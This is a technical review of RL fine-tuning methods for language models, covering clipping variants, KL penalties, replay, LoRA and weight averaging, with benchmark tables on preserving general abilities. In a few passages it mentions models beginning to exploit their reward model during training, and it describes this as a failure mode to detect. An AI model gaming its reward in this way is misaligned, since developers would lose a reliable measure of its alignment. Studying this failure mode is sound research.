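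Like ordinary clipping, the two-outcome measure can't detect shifts in probability between tokens that weren't sampled. Qi and colleagues also tried tracking the 20 most likely tokens separately, which would reveal most of these shifts. In one alignment run, those tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. Scores were about the same with either measure, so the limitation seems to matter little for learning mathematics.

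Li, Wang and colleagues report that BandPO had the highest average accuracy on all four models they tested, 0.8 to 3.1 points above Clip-Higher. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as symmetric clipping and about twice as many as Clip-Higher, so its better results didn't come from clipping less. It clipped hardly any rare tokens at the upper limit and more of the likely ones.

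They also varied the KL limit, which is the nearest these experiments come to comparing a narrow range with a wide one.

| KL limit | 3 billion parameters: average accuracy | 7 billion parameters: average accuracy | 7 billion parameters: solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 20.4 | 50.1 | 69.4 |
| 0.05 | 22.0 | 51.4 | 67.1 |
| 0.10 | 20.3 | 50.6 | 64.7 |

The middle setting gave the best average accuracy, but the differences are small given that each test has only 30 or 40 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved the most problems at least once under the tightest limit, so a tight limit doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. How the limit is divided between rare and likely tokens seems to matter too. When the team loosened BandPO's limits for likely tokens to match Clip-Higher, average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on every model.

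### Measuring change over many tokens

DPPO and BandPO still evaluate each token separately. EPIC and GSPO also factor in the other tokens in the answer, because small changes can add up across tokens to a large one.

Suppose an answer scores well and each of its tokens becomes 2% more likely. Every token's ratio is then 1.02, so token-by-token clipping changes nothing, whether ε is 0.1 or 0.2. GSPO clips the geometric mean of these ratios instead. That mean is also 1.02, which is above GSPO's upper limit of 1.0004, so GSPO removes the gradient from the entire answer.

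EPIC instead multiplies the ratios of all the tokens up to the current one. For rewarded answers, the highest product it allows is the number u, above 1, that satisfies

u − 1 − log u = 0.002 × t ÷ p

where t is the number of tokens so far and p is the geometric mean of their probabilities under the old policy. If p is 0.8, the limit at the twelfth token is about 1.265, and the product of twelve ratios of 1.02 is about 1.268. EPIC therefore keeps the gradients of the first eleven tokens and removes those that follow. It detects the accumulated change that token-by-token clipping misses, without discarding the beginning of the answer as GSPO does.

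Li, Wu and colleagues compared these methods on the 30-billion-parameter model, with three runs each:

| Method | Average accuracy on competition mathematics (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 0.2 on both sides | 28.7 |
| GSPO | 32.8 |
| RIPO | 33.0 |
| DAPO, 0.2 and 0.28 | 35.5 |
| EPIC | 39.3 |

These results don't settle which method is best. GSPO scored below DAPO here, but in the Qwen team's own experiments it beat GRPO with an upper limit of 0.27. RIPO's results on the AIME 2024 competition also differ between papers. Cai and colleagues report improvements over GRPO of up to 60%, but in the EPIC comparison the improvement was 14%, from 23.6 to 26.9. Four of RIPO's creators also worked on EPIC, so bias against RIPO is unlikely to explain the difference. The EPIC team used the other methods' published default settings, which may not have suited its model.

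Developers can also stabilise a mixture-of-experts model without changing the clipping rule. One technique, routing replay, records which sub-networks handled each token and makes the model use them again during training. In a separate comparison, routing replay raised the score of GRPO with Clip-Higher from 34.0 to between 36 and 37, while EPIC scored 38.1 without it. Much of the benefit of a new clipping rule on these models may therefore come from reducing the effects of routing changes.

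### Capping a token's weight

PPO multiplies each token's gradient by the token's ratio. CISPO caps this multiplier but never removes a gradient. If the cap is 5, a token with a ratio of 8 is weighted as if its ratio were 5, and training continues to push it in the same direction. The cap limits a token's influence on each step but not how far its probability can move.

In experiments by Qi and colleagues, CISPO was less stable than DPPO. Training collapsed suddenly on one version of the 30-billion-parameter model, and the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on the 2025 AIME competition declined. In their smaller stability tests, training collapsed sooner with the ratio capped at 3 than with no cap. They suspect that the cap weakens the gradients of rare tokens in particular, which would introduce the same kind of bias as clipping. All of this evidence comes from the creators of a competing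 method.

### Replacing the clip with a penalty

Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) subtracts a penalty that grows as a token's ratio moves away from 1. For a token with ratio r and advantage A, it maximises

r × A − (|A| ÷ 2ε) × (r − 1)²

Like the clipped objective, this objective reaches its highest value at a ratio of 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, but its penalty starts to act much earlier. The table shows the slope of each objective for an advantage of +1 and an ε of 0.2. A negative slope pushes the ratio back down.

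| Ratio | Clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

A smaller ε in clipping affects only tokens whose ratios are near or beyond the edge of the range, while in CFPO it strengthens the pull toward 1 on every token whose ratio differs from 1. The first gradient step on a batch is the same under both methods.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* tests stability by reusing each batch up to 16 times. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with an ε of 0.2 and no KL penalty. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

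| Model | Method | Before training | 2 passes per batch | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B Instruct | GRPO | 52.8 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.5B Instruct | CFPO | 52.8 | 54.4 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| 3B Instruct | GRPO | 64.5 | 65.6 | 45.0 | 8.0 |
| 3B Instruct | CFPO | 64.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| 7B Instruct | GRPO | 75.6 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 8.0 |
| 7B Instruct | CFPO | 75.6 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 75.8 |
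| 7B Base | GRPO | 55.3 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 0.2 |
| 7B Base | CFPO | 55.3 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 20.6 |

Ordinary clipping didn't prevent collapse when training reused the same answers many times. CFPO kept training stable for more passes, but it also failed at 16 passes on the 7-billion-parameter base model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one. At two passes, which is closer to normal practice, the two methods performed about equally well.

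Splitting a batch into as many as eight parts and taking one step on each, as in InstructGPT's training, didn't cause collapse by itself, but it could when combined with four passes over each batch.

The size of the updates doesn't seem to explain why CFPO was more stable than GRPO. In further experiments with the 3-billion-parameter base model, the KL divergence between successive policies was similar under both methods. But GRPO lost entropy faster, and its share of clipped tokens rose sharply before each collapse.

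CFPO's slower learning can lower performance. With four passes per batch, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model scored 57.0% on school mathematics under CFPO, compared with 72.9% under GRPO. The researchers attribute the gap to weaker instruction following, since the CFPO models more often left answers unfinished or wrote them in the wrong language.

The penalty can also be too strong for rare tokens. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that its effect has no upper limit when a token's old probability is tiny. If a rewarded token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.005, its ratio is 5, and at an ε of 0.2 the penalty reverses the token's gradient and makes it 19 times as strong. Their alternative, DRPO, multiplies the penalty by the token's old probability, so the penalty's effect depends on the absolute change in probability. With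 a limit of 0.2, the same token would keep 98% of its normal gradient.

### Effects on alignment and general benchmarks

The CFPO experiments also cover alignment, using the fine-tuned Llama 3 model that lost so much ability under clipped training. The CFPO team changed only the objective and kept the library's default settings. The table shows how scores changed from the fine-tuned model, in percentage points.

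| Test | Clipping, with KL penalty | CFPO, with KL penalty | Clipping, no KL penalty | CFPO, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | −14.3 | −9.3 | −15.1 | −9.4 |
| HellaSwag | −14.9 | −4.2 | −17.6 | −4.5 |
| Winogrande | −18.3 | −10.2 | −18.4 | −10.5 |
| GSM8K | +5.1 | +3.5 | −7.9 | +2.7 |
| MMLU | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.9 | +4.0 | +0.5 | +2.7 |
| Average of the six tests above | −7.2 | −2.6 | −9.8 | −3.1 |
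| IFEval | −12.6 | −4.0 | −15.5 | −5.4 |

CFPO reduced the average loss from 7.2 points to 2.6 with the KL penalty, and from 9.8 to 3.1 without it. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, which may be why the penalty made so little difference to most scores. Losses on ARC and Winogrande remained large.

The model trained with CFPO seems to have learned about as much as the one trained with clipping, which matters because a method can preserve old abilities simply by learning less. On Arena-Hard, a test of how well a model answers difficult user requests, the score rose from 6.5 to 21.8 with clipping and to 20.1 with CFPO. Without the KL penalty, the scores were 22.1 with clipping and 22.5 with CFPO. On AlpacaEval, after a correction for answer length, CFPO scored 11.3 and clipping scored 7.3. The CFPO model's answers stayed about the same length during training, unlike those of the clipped model.

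This is good evidence that the way an algorithm restrains updates can affect how much general ability a model keeps, but weaker evidence for a small clipping range. CFPO weakens a token's gradient as soon as its ratio leaves 1 and pulls the ratio back if it moves too far, and clipping does neither at any value of ε. The researchers didn't vary ε and tested only one model. Some of the benefit may also come from avoiding long answers rather than from smaller changes to the model.

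Looser limits on rare tokens can help alignment training too, at least on preference tests. Qi and colleagues aligned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with DPPO. At step 150, the DPPO model had a reward of 51.3, compared with 36.7 for GRPO, and a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 80.9, compared with 77.1. But a model whose reward rises faster can also start exploiting the reward model sooner, as the DPPO model did later in the run. The team didn't report tests of general knowledge for these models.

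To compare PPO, GRPO and DAPO, Lian used each to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model only on number puzzles, then tested the results on school and competition mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). All three methods improved on the original model on every test. DAPO, which has a wider upper limit and no KL penalty, did best overall once Lian turned off its procedure for selecting training answers. A wider range evidently doesn't have to damage other abilities, but the three methods differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

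## What else protects general abilities during alignment?

Mixing general text into training is the best-supported way to protect general abilities. Averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment takes less compute and also looks promising. The KL penalty is better known than either, but its main benefit is stable training, and experimental results differ on how much ability it preserves.

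### The KL penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used PPO to change GPT-2's writing style and to teach it to summarise articles. They subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score for each answer:

total reward = score − β × log(answer's probability under the current policy ÷ its probability under the reference model)

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence from the current policy to the reference model. Suppose an answer scores 1.5, β is 0.1, and the answer is 20 times as likely under the current policy as under the reference model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the total reward is about 1.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

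The team uses the penalty to keep the answers varied and close to text that the reward model can score reliably. In the style tasks, they also use it to keep the writing coherent and on topic. They don't give preserving unrelated abilities as a reason for the penalty.

In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert derives the policy that training would reach if it maximised the total reward perfectly. This policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(score ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.5. The higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 0.5, and 148 times as likely if β is 0.1.

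This formula doesn't depend on the number of batches, so the penalty limits total drift, which clipping can't do. But the limit can be very loose. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the same difference in score would make the better answer about 72 billion times as likely.

PPO usually charges the penalty at every token, as part of the reward. Guo and colleagues point out that these charges add up over an answer, which may discourage long answers. That is a drawback for a model that is supposed to reason at length. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, using the estimate

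q − log q − 1, where q = reference probability ÷ current probability

This estimate is never negative. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25, q is 2 and the estimate is 0.31. PPO's logarithm for the same token is −0.69, so PPO gives the token a small bonus and applies a penalty only on average over many tokens.

### Adjusting the penalty's strength

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β:

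error = (measured KL − target KL) ÷ target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

One experiment used a target KL of 8 for continuations of 24 tokens. If the measured KL is 12, the raw error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2. A β of 0.100 then becomes 0.102. Even if the KL stays far too high, β needs about 35 such adjustments to double.

A controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compares PPO with and without one, starting from a β of 0.05. It reports a higher reward without KL control, but also a much larger KL divergence. With the controller, the reward began to fall midway through training, because the policy had already moved so far that the penalty outweighed the score. According to Lambert, most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

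### The *Secrets of RLHF* experiments

The best-known argument for the KL penalty comes from a 2023 study by Zheng, Dou and colleagues, who tested PPO's components one at a time on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They concluded that constraints on the policy were the key to stable training, and they recommended the KL penalty over the alternatives. An entropy bonus also worked over long runs, but changing the limit on the bonus by 10% made training fail.

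Their KL coefficient was 0.05. Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and seen no significant effect, possibly because the penalty was too weak. When Zheng, Dou and colleagues varied the coefficient, a weaker penalty consistently led to a higher reward and moved the model further from the original.

They also varied the clipping range, a rare direct comparison in alignment with a reward model. Different values of ε had little effect on the results, and clipping didn't stabilise training the way the KL penalty did. The comparison covers how training progressed, but not general abilities.

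Another test fixed the old policy's probabilities to those of the reference model. The probability ratio then measures total drift from that model, as the advice to keep ε small seems to assume. Training fluctuated only in its later stages. Adding the KL penalty made training even steadier, but the final model performed worse.

Stable training didn't fully protect the model's knowledge. The team's recommended version of PPO includes the KL penalty, but the model's scores still fell on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test covering 52 subjects. Adding pretraining text to PPO, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, made the drop smaller.

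### Does the penalty preserve general abilities?

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven tasks with images, one after another. They ran GRPO both with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) and without one. At the end, average accuracy on the seven tasks was almost the same, 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it.

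The differences are larger on the general tests. MMMU contains university-level questions with images, and POPE checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. When prompted to reason before answering, the model scored higher with the penalty on all three tests, but its results were mixed when it answered directly.

| Test | Prompt | Before training | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty |
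|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | reason first | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | reason first | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE | reason first | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| MMMU | answer directly | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | answer directly | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE | answer directly | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

Without the penalty, the POPE score fell by 12 points when the model used reasoning and rose by 5 points when it didn't. The model could evidently still recognise the objects, so the damage was probably in how it reasoned about them.

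These figures may make training without the penalty look safer than it is, because that training became unstable on the last three tasks and the team restarted it from earlier checkpoints until it succeeded. The penalty didn't guarantee good results either. A model trained with the same penalty coefficient but a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, ReMax, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro with reasoning.

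A KL penalty has also had mixed results in supervised fine-tuning. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on financial and scientific questions with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A weak penalty left forgetting almost unchanged, while a stronger one could reduce learning without restoring the old abilities. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, however, reports that a coefficient of 0.001 reduced forgetting substantially, and that the model learned slightly more than it did under standard fine-tuning. The two studies used different data and training methods, so a coefficient that works in one project may not work in another.

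### Why many reasoning runs drop the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have weakened or removed the KL penalty, partly because they use programs to check answers, such as those to mathematical problems. These programs are harder to exploit than a reward model, so it is less necessary to keep the policy near familiar text. The penalty also slows training when a model has to change a great deal to learn long reasoning. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

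An agent in training may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and some of its answers may come from older weights or from software that calculates slightly different probabilities. The policy being trained may then differ from the one that produced the answers. That gap is the more urgent danger, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't target it.

Lambert and his co-developers measured the trade-off in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Instability grew when tasks took more than 10 turns and was absent when they took fewer than five. Developers of such systems now put more effort into limiting the distance from the sampling policy, for example with the replacements for clipping described earlier. The form of that limit also matters, since Yao and colleagues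 found that standard KL penalties can perform worse than a penalty based on the absolute change in probability.

These choices show what works for reward and stability, but they are weak evidence about whether a model keeps its general abilities. It may keep them without a penalty mainly because it trains on its own answers.

### Replacing the reference model during training

DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty for R1 (β = 0.001) but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Guo and colleagues explain that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps of long-reasoning training. Resetting the reference model lets the policy keep exploring while the penalty still keeps training stable.

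The drawback of resetting the reference model is that the penalty no longer limits total drift. In Lambert's formula, each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(score ÷ β) before rescaling. If training reached the optimum before every reset, four rounds with a β of 0.1 would lead to the same policy as one round with a β of 0.025. The penalty would then behave somewhat like clipping, because its limit would also move with the model, though less often.

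### Learning rate and number of updates

A lower learning rate makes every step smaller, including the first step on a batch, which clipping can't affect. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and then on Spanish, always to the same level of Spanish. Models trained with a lower learning rate on Spanish forgot less English.

A low learning rate can reduce forgetting even when the model learns just as much, but only up to a point. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps and brought no further improvement.

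This was supervised training of models with 6 million parameters, and there is less evidence for PPO. Learning rates in alignment have varied. Ziegler and colleagues used about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for style and 7 × 10⁻⁶ for summaries, 28 and 14 times the rate in the *Secrets of RLHF* experiments. The learning rate may also explain part of the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning. Lai and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning and 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning.

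The number of training updates also matters on its own. Extra passes over each batch caused collapses in the CFPO experiments, and mixing pretraining data into InstructGPT's training protected its general abilities less well in a longer run.

### Training small added matrices

LoRA freezes the original weights. For each large weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the large one. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Since the original weights don't change, one might expect the model to forget little.

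The evidence that LoRA protects general abilities is weak. Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then on mathematics. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* also reports very significant forgetting under standard LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights, but the matrices it adds affect every answer, so the model's behaviour still changes.

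LoRA reduced the alignment tax when Lin and colleagues used it with rejection sampling, but it also lowered the reward. *Towards Continual Learning* proposes restricting the directions in which the weights can move, and reports that this protects general abilities more consistently.

### Replaying earlier data

Replay means continuing to train on earlier or similar material alongside the new task. The combined loss is

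loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replayed text

where λ sets the strength of the protection. The replay loss can reward the model for predicting the old text, as in InstructGPT's pretraining mix. Alternatively, it can penalise the KL divergence from the original model on that text. Unlike the usual KL penalty in alignment, a penalty on general text can protect the model's French even if no alignment prompt is in French.

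Pretraining data is often secret, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompted a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model with only the marker that starts a text, and it produced passages resembling web pages, stories and computer code. They then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with a KL penalty on these passages. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

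The choice of replay loss made a large difference. Another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the KL penalty, but training the chat model to predict that data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, probably because the text came from an unfamiliar source and predicting it was another new task.

Replay works less well when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it could improve its Spanish only by losing English. A model of the same size pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without that loss.

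Other studies found smaller benefits. When Lai and colleagues replayed 25% of earlier data during supervised fine-tuning, average forgetting on three image tasks fell from 4.4 points to 2.8. With GRPO and no replay, it was 0.4. Combining replay with a KL penalty may help more. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using both, with a KL coefficient of 0.001, reduced forgetting more than sevenfold with no loss of learning.

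Most of these experiments used supervised training. InstructGPT and the C-Eval result are the main evidence that replay also helps during PPO.

### Averaging weights before and after alignment

Developers can also repair some of the loss after training, by averaging each weight's values before and after alignment:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

With α at 0.2, averaging changes a weight that rose from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.52. Lin and colleagues compared averaging after training with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights or outputs, and averaging during training. All of these alternatives reduced the alignment tax but lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging after training gave nearly the best trade-off at every setting.

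It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed sample, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was still too small.

Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both reward and scores on general tests. The team attributes this to lower layers representing basic features of language, which alignment and other tasks share. They therefore developed a version that gives the lower, middle and upper layers different values of α, and applied it to two released chat models trained with DPO.

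| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Reading comprehension | Common sense | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

The improvements are small, but no score fell. Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which by their formula keeps only 20% of the change made by alignment. That is surprisingly little for a setting that they say doesn't hurt alignment. Developers should test several values, which takes little compute because averaging requires no further training.

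### Stopping early

Early stopping limits how far the model drifts during training. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, reading comprehension and translation declined as the reward rose, so stopping early preserved more of these abilities but left the model less aligned. Early stopping is more useful against over-optimisation, where a higher reward no longer reflects better alignment.

The distribution of reward scores may help developers decide when to stop training, which the average score doesn't show. Zheng, Dou and colleagues saw a stable distribution develop a long tail after their model began to exploit the reward model. They argue that the best version of a model comes before that point. Developers who save regular checkpoints can go back to that version.

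### Setting ε alongside these controls

A reasonable starting point for PPO with a reward model is an ε of 0.2. This is mostly custom, since few projects have compared values. For GRPO on mathematics, experiments support a lower range of 0.2 and an upper range of 0.28. Four measurements then help to show whether ε is the setting to change:

1. **The share of clipped tokens.** It was 0.5% to 2% in Hugging Face's reruns of OpenAI's code. If it is close to zero, a moderate change in ε will do little. No experiment has established a safe share.
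2. **The KL divergence from the old policy.** A sudden rise means that single updates have become larger.
3. **The KL divergence from the reference model.** This measures drift. Developers estimate it by scoring the policy's answers under both models and subtracting the log-probabilities. Lambert says a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.
4. **General benchmarks.** These should include reading comprehension, translation, common sense and instruction following, because MMLU can stay flat while other scores fall.

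Developers who track drift still need the benchmarks. Shenfeld and colleagues found that drift predicts forgetting, but in some of the comparisons by Padmanabhan and colleagues, the models that drifted further forgot less. A KL limit from one project also may not suit another. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL target of 8 for 24 tokens, or about 0.33 per token, which is close to the level at which the models in Sabbaghi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments lost nearly all their helpfulness.

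The table suggests what to change first. The symptoms can overlap, so it is safer to change one setting at a time.

| Symptom | First change to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no tokens are clipped | leave ε alone and look elsewhere | follows from the formula |
| Clipping and KL from the old policy both jump | fewer passes per batch or a lower learning rate, then a smaller ε | experiments for fewer passes; custom for the order |
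| Ratios differ from 1 before the first step | fix the mismatch between the sampling and training software | experiments |
| Entropy falls and clipping mostly stops rare tokens from rising | a higher upper range | experiments on mathematics |
| Reward rises but independent ratings fall | return to an earlier checkpoint, then strengthen the KL penalty or improve the reward model | experiments for the penalty; custom for the order |
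| General scores fall as KL from the reference model grows | a stronger KL penalty, replay or weight averaging | mixed results for the penalty; experiments for the others |
| General scores fall although KL from the reference model is small | replay of general text, since the alignment prompts may not cover the lost ability | experiments, mostly supervised |
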